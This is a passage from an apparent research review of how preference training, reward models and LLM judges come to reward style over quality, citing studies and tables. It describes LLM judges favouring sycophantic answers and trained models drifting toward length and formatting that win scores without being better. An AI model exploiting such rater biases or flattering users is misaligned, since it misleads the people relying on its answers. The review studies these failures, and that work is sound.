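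Wang and colleagues keep the chosen and rejected answers from becoming too similar by letting rejected answers come from the initial model. In each iteration, the current model and the initial model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The chosen answer is the highest-scoring of the current model's seven, and the rejected answer is the lowest-scoring of all fourteen. They train a temporary "future" model on these pairs, replace the chosen answer whenever the future model writes a better one, and then train the current model on the improved pairs. Each iteration needs two rounds of training, so they compare two iterations of this method with four of ordinary self-rewarding.

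The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares each answer with one from GPT-4. The length-controlled win rate is a statistical estimate of what the win rate would be if the two answers were equally long.

| Training | Average length (start = 100) | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 100 | 6.0% | 8.7% |
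| Self-rewarding, iteration 1 | 118 | 11.0% | 13.3% |
| Self-rewarding, iteration 2 | 135 | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Self-rewarding, iteration 3 | 141 | 17.1% | 17.5% |
| Self-rewarding, iteration 4 | 142 | 19.7% | 19.9% |
| Past and future answers, iteration 1 | 137 | 19.1% | 20.5% |
| Past and future answers, iteration 2 | 156 | 29.4% | 27.9% |

Under ordinary self-rewarding, answers grew 18% longer in the first iteration but only 1% longer in the fourth, while the length-controlled win rate was still rising. If the model had been drifting, length should have kept growing as quality levelled off, so the stalling account fits this one feature better.

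The remedy improved quality and made answers longer. Old rejected answers seem to account for most of the improvement, since using them without the future model gave a win rate of 29.1% after four iterations. But the initial model wrote shorter answers on this benchmark. Pairing its answers with newer ones probably makes length a better predictor of which answer won, so the remedy may widen the style gap along with the quality gap. The ICML 2026 abstract of *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the remedy also helps in online reinforcement learning on mathematics.

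Signs of drift appear in the same paper when a fixed outside judge, AutoJ-13B, replaces the model's own scoring. In the fourth iteration of self-rewarding, the win rate rose from 28.1% to 28.9%, but the length-controlled rate fell from 21.4% to 19.6%. In the second iteration with past and future answers, the win rate rose from 31.3% to 35.4%, while the length-controlled rate fell from 26.6% to 19.9%. Both results are consistent with longer answers winning without being better. Scores on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, rose in both cases, so the models may still have improved on some prompts. Whether training stalls or drifts may therefore depend on the judge as well as on how answers are sampled.

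*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* gives a lower bound on the time reinforcement learning with a reward model needs to raise the reward by a fixed amount. The bound is proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the learned reward among the initial model's answers to a prompt, averaged over prompts. In the additive example, V falls from 5 to 0.545 when quality saturates and style keeps varying, so the minimum time roughly doubles. If style variation shrinks in the same proportion as quality, V falls to 0.05 and the minimum time rises 4.6-fold. Real training could slow down more than these minimums imply.

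The same paper's experiments also suggest why a flawed reward might work better early in training. A large reward model stood in for people's true preferences. For the first couple of epochs, training on this model raised the true reward more slowly than training on a less accurate imitation whose scores varied more. The researchers had put all the rewards on a common scale, so the difference was not simply due to the imitation's scores being larger. With longer training, the gains from imitations levelled off sooner and could reverse. A reward model that also scores style could have the same early advantage.

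In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) ran three iterations of DPO on Llama 3 8B, with a separate reward model in place of human raters. Training on randomly chosen on-policy pairs improved the model moderately at first, then made it worse. Training on pairs whose responses had nearly equal implicit DPO rewards under the trained model kept improving it. Those responses were close only by the model's own measure, and the separate reward model could still detect useful differences between them.

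### Ways to reopen the gap

Developers can get more pairs that differ in correctness by taking the two answers from different models. In the earlier example, two samples from one model that was right 80% of the time differed in correctness in only 10% of pairs. Two models with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would differ in 32%. Real models share much of their training data and many of their mistakes, so the gain is likely to be smaller. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes Meta's use of this method, in which it could train the models on different mixes of data to give them different strengths.

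A reward model can train on answers from other models and lose little accuracy on the current model's answers. In the experiments on reward variance, replacing a quarter of the on-policy prompts' pairs with pairs from the general collection lowered accuracy on the model's own answers only from 66.0% to 65.6% and raised accuracy on the general collection from 63% to 73%.

But as PRISM showed, answers from different models can differ more in style, tone and willingness to answer than in substance, so mixing models could create more of the differences that secondary preferences are about. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to limit this. Over 15 versions of Meta's social chat models, the team sampled alternative answers from a pool of models or had a model rewrite them, then filtered the pairs by differences in length and emoji count to stop the reward model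 from relying on superficial features.

Annotators can also write a better answer when neither sample is good enough. Nie and colleagues had them do this when both answers broke the instructions for the chatbot's character. Llama 3's annotators could edit the answer they had chosen, and the edited answer then ranked first, the original choice second and the rejected answer last. Editing can fix an error that every sample shares, which drawing more samples is unlikely to do.

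Developers can also look for prompts that the model still sometimes fails. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that two independent samples differ in correctness is 2p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. Meta made Llama 3's prompts more complex after each round to target areas where the model lagged. Nie and colleagues monitored prompt difficulty using reward scores and asked some annotators to mildly challenge the model to break character.

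Their figures show why developers have to keep searching for such failures. The share of answers that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over the project. If violations occurred independently in the two answers, the share of pairs with exactly one violation would have fallen from 39% to 11%. Seven of the eight models deployed after the public launch still increased engagement in controlled tests. Engagement was the project's main goal, so this shows that training continued to work, but not that the answers became more accurate.

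Harder prompts can replace true saturation with rater-limited saturation, because a question hard enough to make a strong model fail half the time may also be too hard for a rater to check.

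## How human raters choose between answers of nearly equal quality

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of how people treat equally correct answers. It proposes that raters favour typical text, meaning text that is familiar and easy to predict. Psychologists have found that people like things more after seeing them often, and that a statement seems truer when it is easy to read. The paper measures typicality as the probability that a base model (a language model trained only to continue text) gives to an answer.

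One study tested whether typicality predicts which of two equally correct answers human raters find more helpful. It used HelpSteer, a data set in which annotators graded each answer separately for correctness, overall helpfulness and other qualities, and compared 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness grade. A Bradley-Terry fit gave typicality a weight, α, of 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 (standard error 0.07 for both). Answers one standard deviation more typical than their rival won 17 to 19 percentage points more often than answers one standard deviation less typical.

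They then worked out what such a taste would do in training. Suppose the reward is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the answer's real quality and π_ref is the reference model. The closed-form optimum multiplies π_ref by exp(r/β). The typicality term contributes exp((α/β) · log π_ref), which is π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying the two gives

π_opt(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

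Among equally good answers, the second factor is constant, so the trained model raises the reference probabilities to the power γ. If the reference model tells one of two equally good jokes three times as often as the other, the trained model tells it nine times as often when γ = 2 and 27 times as often when γ = 3. Lowering the sampling temperature to 1/γ would have the same effect. If developers reset the reference to the newly trained model each round and the preference for base-model text persists, the exponent grows to 1 + tα/β after t rounds.

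However, the estimates of α cannot go straight into this formula, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. For answers of 200 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of only 0.003 on the total. With β = 0.1, γ is then about 1.03, not 6.7, and with β = 0.01 it is about 1.3. An exponent this small can still matter, because whole answers differ greatly in probability. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 per token in average log-probability, training with β = 0.01 multiplies the odds in favour of the more typical one by about 300.

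### What equal correctness leaves open

The regression included only pairs in which one answer had a higher helpfulness grade, so the annotators had already found one more useful than the other. An equally correct answer can still ramble or miss the point, and such an answer may also be less typical. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that improbable sampled text is often defective. Raising the temperature reduces coherence more reliably than it increases novelty, and quality falls at both very high and very low probabilities. HelpSteer's annotators had also graded coherence and verbosity, but the regression adjusted for neither. Some of α may therefore reflect a primary preference for text that reads properly.

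People do not always favour text that resembles a model's, either. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which people and language models chose between product descriptions written by people and by models. The language models chose GPT-4's descriptions 77–95% of the time, but people chose GPT-4's only 36% of the time and GPT-3.5's 29% of the time. Post-training tends to make a model's writing more predictable, so a general taste for predictable text should have led people to favour the models' descriptions. The taste may depend on the task, or α may partly reflect something correlated with predictability in HelpSteer.

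Zhang and colleagues did not vary the quality gap, but a second regression partly shows the effect of a wider gap. It covered 28,283 pairs, including those with different correctness grades. After adjusting for that difference, α was 0.46 with one base model and 0.49 with the other. Typicality thus seems to count slightly more when answers are equally correct, as a threshold rule like Tversky's would predict. But α could also be smaller here because logistic regression gives smaller weights when it leaves out other influences on the choice, and there are probably more of these when answers differ in quality.

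The same results also provide some evidence against the hypothesis. A difference of one standard deviation in typicality multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42–1.47 among equally correct answers and by 1.80–1.83 among all pairs. The weight per unit of typicality was no smaller among equally correct answers, so the differences in typicality must have been smaller, about half as large judging by these figures. In the additive model, this means σs was lower where the gap in correctness was zero. If σs also falls as a model improves, style will gain less influence over choices than the hypothesis assumes.

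### Noisy choices that lean one way

The rate at which raters agree is a poor guide to whether their near-tie choices lean in a consistent direction. Suppose all raters give headings a style advantage of 0.4, so that each picks the answer with headings 60% of the time when quality is tied. Two raters then make the same choice on 52% of pairs (0.6² + 0.4²), close to the 50% expected if they chose at random. Yet over 1,000 such comparisons, the share choosing headings has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so a reward model could easily learn the preference.

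Researchers often report low agreement between raters on subjective tasks, but an average over thousands of pairs can still be stable, and training responds to the average. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), a study of creative writing, warns that when agreement is near chance, the majority vote depends on which annotators happened to take part. That warning applies to the verdict on any one pair of stories.

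Meta's results for *Llama 2* give an idea of how much direction there was in 2023. Its helpfulness reward model predicted raters' choices with the following accuracy on new pairs:

| Rater's grade for the preferred answer | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |

Raters also agreed with one another less on the closer pairs. If the reward model had learned every preference that raters shared, its accuracy of 54.7% would correspond to an average advantage of about 0.2 in log-odds for the favoured answer, half that in the headings example. The true advantage could be larger, because the model may have missed some shared preferences. It may also come from small differences in quality that raters sensed but could not name, rather than from style.

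Later results are less clear. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reward models and LLM judges predicted people's choices between similar responses 57–65% of the time, about as well as they predicted choices on English prompts in general (59–66%). But similar responses aren't always nearly equal in quality, because two answers can be identical except for one wrong number.

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that a reward model for summaries correctly predicted 79.5% of the choices with the lowest confidence score, 1, and 76.5% of those with the highest, 9. If the scale ran from unsure to sure, raters were about as predictable when unsure as when sure. The paper does not explain this result. The scale may instead have been two-sided, with 1 meaning certainty about one summary and 9 certainty about the other, in which case the result would not be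 evidence about near-ties.

A preference must also last from one round to the next to accumulate. In Meta's social chat project, Nie and colleagues tested reward models on batches of comparisons collected after the models' training data. Accuracy was about 55–60% on comparisons from fixed conversations and 50–55% on those from live ones. Adding a batch to the training data improved accuracy on that batch but not on earlier ones, and the team concluded that each batch captured fairly distinct preferences. Preferences carried over less than one would expect if a strong, constant taste decided most pairs. However, the team filtered by length and emoji count, which would have removed some of the tastes most likely to persist.

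### Raters who contradict themselves

People with no real preference between two answers may still give one when asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, distinguish several sources of such unreliable responses. Some people have no view and answer anyway (a non-attitude). Others form a preference on the spot from whatever seems important at that moment (a constructed preference). Responses can also be artefacts, for example of misreading the task.

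The researchers examined cases in which one person rated nearly the same thing twice on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, where people rated models' answers, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 such cases. They looked more closely at 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical, and classed 57% of them as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later.

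The second data set, PluriHarms, has 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Annotators who were more consistent than the median gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the others, so the inconsistencies did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

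That figure does not show that the remaining annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so selecting consistent annotators may partly mean selecting severe ones. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

The harm results provide little direct evidence about style, because PluriHarms contains ratings of prompts, not of answers that differ in length or layout. Ratings given one at a time also vary with how a person uses the scale that day, and comparing answers side by side removes much of this variation. Even so, unreliable responses need not cancel out in these comparisons either. Ghafouri and colleagues expect preferences to be stable when one answer is clearly better and doubtful when neither is. A preference constructed during the comparison depends on whatever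 stands out, which may well be the headings when the answers are nearly equal.

Raters' working conditions could also push their unreliable choices in a common direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, hypothesize that raters under prolonged strain may start to reward different qualities, such as emotional reassurance, but they have not yet measured this effect. If many raters work under the same conditions, collecting more labels would not average out the resulting bias.

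### Ties and forced choices

The number of comparisons that can be decided this way depends on how often raters see no difference and whether they can declare a tie. The highest tie rate in *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a paper on training with ties, is 29.4%, for an early set of votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena). That figure may include votes that both answers were bad. In UltraFeedback, a large set of answers scored by GPT-4, 17.0% of pairs had equal scores.

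In a standard DPO data set made from UltraFeedback, 12.1% of pairs have tied scores, but one answer in each pair is still labeled as preferred. In one example, two answers correctly describe Ninette de Valois as a dancer, choreographer and founder of the Royal Ballet. Both scored 8.5, but one is marked as chosen and the other as rejected. These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier, and a single figure for each data set cannot show whether ties become more common as models improve.

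When NVIDIA collected comparisons for HelpSteer2, it left out the tie option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look for small differences (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2024, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). Three to five people judged each pair, calling one answer slightly better, better or much better, or rejecting both as invalid. The team averaged the three most similar judgments and rounded the result. Because annotators disagreed, 22% of pairs still came out at zero, and the team left those out of training. Some annotators wrote that the two answers were equal even though they could not select a tie.

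The annotators had also graded each answer separately for helpfulness. Among pairs with equal grades, 45.5% still showed what Wang and colleagues call a consistent preference for one answer. They take this as a sign that direct comparison picks up finer differences than separate grades do. But their procedure would find many such preferences even if each annotator chose one answer at random as slightly better. Three annotators would all agree 25% of the time. With four, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and the procedure would count this as a consensus because it keeps only the three most similar judgments. With five, at least three would always agree. An even mix of pairs with three and four annotators would therefore produce a "consistent" preference in 44% of cases by chance.

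The order of the answers may also have decided some choices. Annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of that difference came from "slightly better" judgments. The second answer may have come from stronger models more often, or annotators may have favoured the answer they read last. Favouring the last answer would be a shared way of breaking ties, but a model would learn nothing about how to write from it if developers randomised the order.

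### Instructions as tie-breakers

Paid raters follow guidelines as well as their own tastes. NVIDIA told annotators to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to call an answer "slightly better" only if the two answers did not differ in instruction-following or correctness, and to prefer the shorter one if everything else was tied. NVIDIA therefore chose the secondary preferences that should settle near-ties, and different instructions could have led the same raters to choose differently.

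The guidelines' example shows why a preference for brevity might rarely affect ratings. The longer of two correct explanations of photosynthesis, which has a numbered list and bullet points, is rated slightly better because of its style, formatting and additional facts. Formatting ranks above length, and a longer answer can nearly always offer an extra fact, so annotators who follow the rules closely could still favour longer answers in most near-ties.

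Annotators also had to explain each choice. A language model classified the explanations for 6,618 pairs; 78% discussed helpfulness and 61% correctness. Only 6% mentioned tone, such as friendliness or humour, and 1.4% mentioned similarity to the user's style or views. Wang and colleagues attribute this focus on substance to their instructions. If the explanations are accurate, they are evidence against the idea that secondary preferences dominate carefully supervised comparisons.

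The 6% understates how often the reasons mentioned style. About 38% discussed how well written the answers were, 24% their length or concision, and 13.5% their structure. The tally also combines near-ties with pairs that had a clear winner. People who know what they are supposed to value may give an approved reason for a choice they made on other grounds. But Slovic's experiments suggest that people settle hard choices in ways they can justify, so having to write a reason may make raters pay more attention to accuracy.

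### Adjusting for style on Arena

Arena's voters receive no such instructions. To separate how well models answer from how they present their answers, the site introduced an adjustment called style control in 2024. It adds measures of style to the Bradley-Terry regression that ranks the models:

log-odds of A beating B = (θ_A − θ_B) + b · (style of A − style of B)

Here θ is a model's strength and b is the weight of style. The style measures include the answer's length and its number of headings, lists and bold passages. Every pair of answers contributes to the estimates, and the adjusted ranking orders models by θ. A model that wins mainly by writing long, heavily formatted answers falls in this ranking.

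The method provides limited evidence about saturation because it uses the same b for all pairs, so it can't show whether style matters more in near-ties. A researcher could let b vary with the difference in strength between the models, but this would measure the quality gap only roughly, since a strong model and a weak one often tie on an easy question. The adjustment also doesn't separate a taste for length from the value of what a longer answer contains. If users prefer long answers because they include something useful, b will include the effect of a primary preference.

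### Errors that raters miss or forgive

Rater-limited saturation depends on raters missing errors. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used 5,240 non-tied votes to study how much errors matter to Arena's voters. They had GPT-4-Turbo grade the answers on properties such as clarity, friendliness and richness of information, and list factual errors, contradictions and mistakes in mathematics or code by severity. They then used a regression on all 29 properties to estimate how often an answer would win if it did better on one property and equally well on the rest. They also had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same pairs of answers.

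| The answer has fewer | Chance that people prefer it | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| Moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| Severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |

People barely reacted to minor or moderate errors. Avoiding moderate errors raised the log-odds of an answer being preferred by about 0.1, roughly a quarter of the advantage that Movva and colleagues' results imply for Markdown on Arena. When users asked for advice, they most favoured rich information, length and good formatting. They also tended to dislike answers that admitted their limits. NVIDIA, by contrast, instructed its annotators to prefer an answer that expresses uncertainty when a question has no definite answer, and to search the internet when unsure about a fact.

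The regression probably understates how much people care about errors. Four of the researchers agreed with only 85% of the errors GPT-4-Turbo had found, and measurement mistakes usually make an effect look smaller. The method also assumes in advance that most effects are near zero, which pulls its estimates toward zero. Comparing people with GPT-4-Turbo exaggerates the difference between them, because GPT-4-Turbo also judged the answers and was likely to penalise mistakes it could recognise.

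These votes also cannot show whether people missed the errors or noticed them and did not mind. A voter who notices a wrong date in a recipe's history and still prefers the recipe has made a reasonable choice. It counts as rater-limited saturation only if the voter missed the date. A researcher could distinguish the two cases by pointing out the error and seeing whether the voter switches to the other answer.

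### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies the quality gap while holding differences in style fixed. In existing data the two change together. For example, equally correct answers span a narrower range of typicality. An experimenter could separate the two by taking a correct answer, planting errors of increasing severity in copies of it, and writing every version both in plain prose and with headings, at the same length. Raters would then compare versions at each size of quality gap, with the headings sometimes on the better answer and sometimes on the worse one.

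If raters add style to quality, headings should shift the log-odds of choosing an answer by the same amount whatever the quality gap. Under a threshold rule, raters consider style only when quality is nearly equal, so headings should matter only in near-ties. If near-tie choices are noise, headings should have no consistent effect there. Suppose headings raise the log-odds by 0.4 when quality is tied. A study with about 700 independent comparisons at a tie and another 700 at a quality gap of 2 log-odds would have an 80% chance of detecting that this effect disappears at the larger gap.

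Showing some raters the same pair twice would help separate passing moods from personal tastes, and showing each pair to several raters would help separate personal tastes from shared ones. Giving half the raters a reference answer and plenty of time to check would test for rater-limited saturation. If headings decided fewer of these raters' choices on pairs with planted errors, the original problem would have been that raters could not see the difference in quality.

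## What reward models and LLM judges learn from close comparisons

Reward models and LLM judges, rather than people, rate most of the answers a model writes during training. People's secondary preferences therefore affect training mostly through these automated raters, which may weaken or exaggerate those preferences, or add ones that people never had.

### How a tie-breaker becomes part of the score

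Take again the reward model r = a·q + b·s, with weights a on quality and b on style, and let Δr be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. For each comparison, training with the Bradley-Terry loss changes the style weight b in proportion to

(1 − σ(Δr)) · (s_chosen − s_rejected)

The first factor is the probability the reward model gave to the answer the rater rejected. It is 0.5 if the two scores are equal and 0.05 if the chosen answer already leads by 3. A near-tie therefore changes the weights about ten times as much as a pair the model already ranks confidently. Because the answers in a near-tie hardly differ in quality, nearly all of that change is to b.

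If raters pick the answer with headings in 60% of ties, most of the changes to b cancel out, and b settles at about 0.4, where the model also predicts 60%. If they pick it every time, no finite weight fits the labels exactly, so b keeps rising until training stops.

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested the unanimous case. They took UltraFeedback pairs whose scores differed by more than one point, so that one answer was clearly better, and removed any pair containing the formatting under study. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for bold type or a list, and always labelled the formatted answer as better. The table shows how often the resulting reward models favoured the formatted version in 200 new pairs that also differed only in formatting.

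| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Favours bold type | Favours lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The largest addition in the table was at most about 500 pairs. The rest of the data had wide quality gaps and no formatting, so the model could not learn anything about lists from it directly. This is good evidence that a reward model can learn a style preference from exact ties alone, even when there are very few.

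Real raters are less consistent. If they chose the list in 60% of ties, it would take five times as many ties, or 3.5% of the data, to give the reward model the same initial push toward lists. Near-ties could easily exceed that small share late in training. But real data also contain formatted answers that lose because they are wrong, which helps a reward model separate formatting from quality.

### From a slight preference to a fixed rule

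These win rates show which answer scored higher, but not by how much. The size of the gap matters because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time. Suppose it has correctly learned that headings add 0.4 to an answer's score. When two answers are otherwise tied, human raters would choose the one with headings 60% of the time, but the reward model would always score it higher. If developers then label the higher-scoring answer as "chosen", the 60% preference becomes 100% in the new labels.

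This hardening depends on how developers use the reward model's scores. Reinforcement learning uses the size of the scores, so a small advantage for headings stays small. DPO on pairs labelled by a reward model uses only which response scored higher, not by how much. Automated labelling can therefore strengthen a secondary preference in near-ties even when the reward model has learned it accurately.

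Zhang and colleagues then trained language models with their biased reward models. In their DPO runs, the language model wrote five answers to each prompt, and the researchers paired the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. After training, the model used bold type and lists more often. When they repeated the process with new answers, one iteration on 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as offline training on 60,000, and further iterations increased it more. They also reset the reference model at each iteration, which lets small biases accumulate.

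Lists became more common during training even with the baseline reward model, which scored otherwise identical responses almost the same with or without them. Lists may have accompanied something else it rewarded, such as length or fuller content. A rise in formatting during training is therefore not enough to show that the reward model rewards formatting itself.

A better remedy was to train two scores together, one for quality and one for formatting, and use only the quality score. This cut the preference for lists from 92.5% to 54% without lowering accuracy on a standard test. Deleting every pair that contained bold type or lists worked poorly, since it removed 57% of the data and made the reward model less accurate.

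LLM judges already have such preferences from their own training, so they don't need to learn them from a developer's comparisons. In the same kind of test, GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time and the version with a list 76% of the time. If a developer replaces human raters with such a judge, the comparisons will reflect one fairly consistent set of preferences instead of many people's differing ones.

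### People and models on the same pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared automated raters with people on five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to exaggerate the feature. A second rewrite removed the exaggeration. Each pair consisted of these two rewrites, so both answers would share any side effects of rewriting. Three people, four reward models and three LLM judges compared the answers in each pair.

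The models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. On average, people slightly disliked the exaggerated features. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model.

The disagreement rate includes disagreements that have nothing to do with favouring a feature, so a high rate does not by itself show a bias. If people prefer the exaggerated version in half the pairs, a model whose choices are unrelated to theirs will disagree with them half the time, however often it chooses the exaggerated version. For sycophancy, the reward models disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs even though they chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did. The LLM judges clearly favoured sycophancy, choosing the sycophantic answer in roughly 75–85% of pairs,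 compared with about 50% for people.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data to find out where the models' preferences came from. When only one answer was structured, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. In the controlled pairs, models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time. Hardening could produce this increase even if the models did not exaggerate the preference. A 65.5% preference corresponds to a score advantage of 0.64. If other differences between the two rewrites changed the score by a standard deviation of about 0.5, a reward model with exactly that advantage would favour structure in about 89.5% of pairs. The people in the experiment liked structure about as much as the reward models did, so the models seem to have learned a real secondary preference.

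Jargon seems to have affected the score for a different reason. In the training data, people chose the answer with more jargon 54.4% of the time, but they liked jargon less when it was the main difference between two answers. The reward models ranked more than half of these pairs differently than people did. Jargon probably accompanied better answers in the training data, and the reward models learned to treat it as a sign of quality. This could happen without any near-ties, and more of the same data would not correct it.

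The researchers then tried to correct the reward models with counterfactual data. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and kept the chosen answer as the winner. Fine-tuning on these pairs reduced the models' overall disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

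The correction worked best for vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 points. Disagreement rose for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. In the added pairs, the answer with the feature always loses, so the reward model learns to penalise the feature whether or not people like it. A developer has to know how much people value a feature before correcting for it, and this is hard to tell from ordinary training data.

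### Subtle errors in a better style

All of these pairs were meant to differ mainly in style, so they can't show how style competes with quality. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, sets style against planted or naturally occurring errors. It contains a correct and an incorrect answer to each of 1,327 prompts, both from the same strong model, GPT-4o, except for some harmful answers in the safety part. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed version in plain text and a detailed version with Markdown. Comparing every correct version with every incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

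The best-scoring reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, ranked the correct answer higher in 89.0% of comparisons where that answer was also more elaborate in style. Accuracy was 74.7% when the styles matched and 46.6% when the incorrect answer was more elaborate. If score differences follow a normal distribution with the same spread in all three cases, these figures imply that a more elaborate style raised an answer's score about as much as being correct did.

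In one of the paper's examples, a factual error barely lowered the score from another reward model. A correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition received 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a clause about "the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics" to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66. This is rater-limited saturation in an automated rater, since the model scored the first two sentences almost equally and gave the longer wrong one a higher score for its length.

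Style mattered most where errors were hardest to detect. When the incorrect answer was more elaborate, the Skywork model's accuracy was 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in code. Its accuracy in chat and safety must have averaged about 64%, since the overall figure is the average of the four domains. The additive model predicts this pattern even with a constant weight on style. But mathematics and safety answers differ in many other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the quality gap.

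Automated raters may also use style as evidence of which model wrote an answer. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024) examined LLM judges on mathematics problems where one answer was right and the other wrong. When the weaker model had the right answer, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%. The paper suggests that stronger models write more convincingly. Style is usually a useful clue, since the stronger model is more often right. When both answers come from the same model, as in on-policy training, style is a much weaker clue to correctness, but a judge may still use it.

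Newer reward models are less easily misled by style. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers with a known human preference so that a feature, such as more attractive formatting, favored the worse answer. Formatting reversed 46.8% of initially correct verdicts for an updated version of the Skywork model and 20.4% for its successor, Skywork-Reward-V2. Across all the features that applied to reward models, the figures were 20.6% and 11.4%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more and better-filtered preference data.

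Even the lower figure may overstate the bias. After the rewriting, 288 of the successor's verdicts changed from right to wrong, but 243 changed from wrong to right. Its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, and the difference between the two counts was not statistically significant. Many of these pairs may have been so close that any rewriting could change the verdict in either direction. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older judge, showed a clear bias, with 1,087 verdicts changing from right to wrong and only 118 from wrong to right. The weight that automated raters give to style thus depends on their training, and developers have been able to reduce it while models were improving. Because the additive model assumes a constant weight, it may exaggerate drift over several generations of reward models.

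### Position as a test of close calls

LLM judges often favour an answer because it comes first or last. Researchers can use this bias to study close calls, since swapping two answers cannot change which is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) sampled two similar answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and found that most judges favoured the one shown first, though they recognised exact copies as ties. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) covered 15 judges and more than 150,000 evaluations, and found that position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the answers and only weakly on the length of the material.

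The hypothesis predicts this for a feature unrelated to quality, such as position. But judges need not give position more weight when answers are close, just as with style in the additive model. If a judge adds a fixed bonus to the first answer, swapping the answers changes the verdict only when the quality gap is smaller than the bonus.

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, tested the effect of removing another easy cue, length. Four language models summarised 200 Guardian science articles, and four judges compared the summaries. The longer summary won 74% of the decided comparisons. After the models rewrote their summaries to about 10% of the article's length, the longer one won 57%. Among these length-matched summaries, swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the judge and the prompt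 layout. Judges usually favoured the summary placed next to the article.

Zarei and colleagues interpret position as a fallback when two summaries differ little in quality, but their evidence is indirect. The pairs with reversed verdicts were only negligibly more similar in wording and meaning than the others. However, nearly all the pairs were very similar, and similarity is a poor measure of the quality gap because a single wrong fact can make one of two almost identical summaries much worse. They also ran the main position tests only on length-matched summaries, so it isn't clear whether position has more influence when summaries are similar in length.

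If a judge decides near-ties by the position of the answers, this could slow the drift in style, because style doesn't affect those decisions when developers randomise the order. Removing position bias by averaging the judge's scores over both orders could therefore give style more influence over the remaining near-ties, unless the developer also removes style bias.

### Preferences that never reach the score

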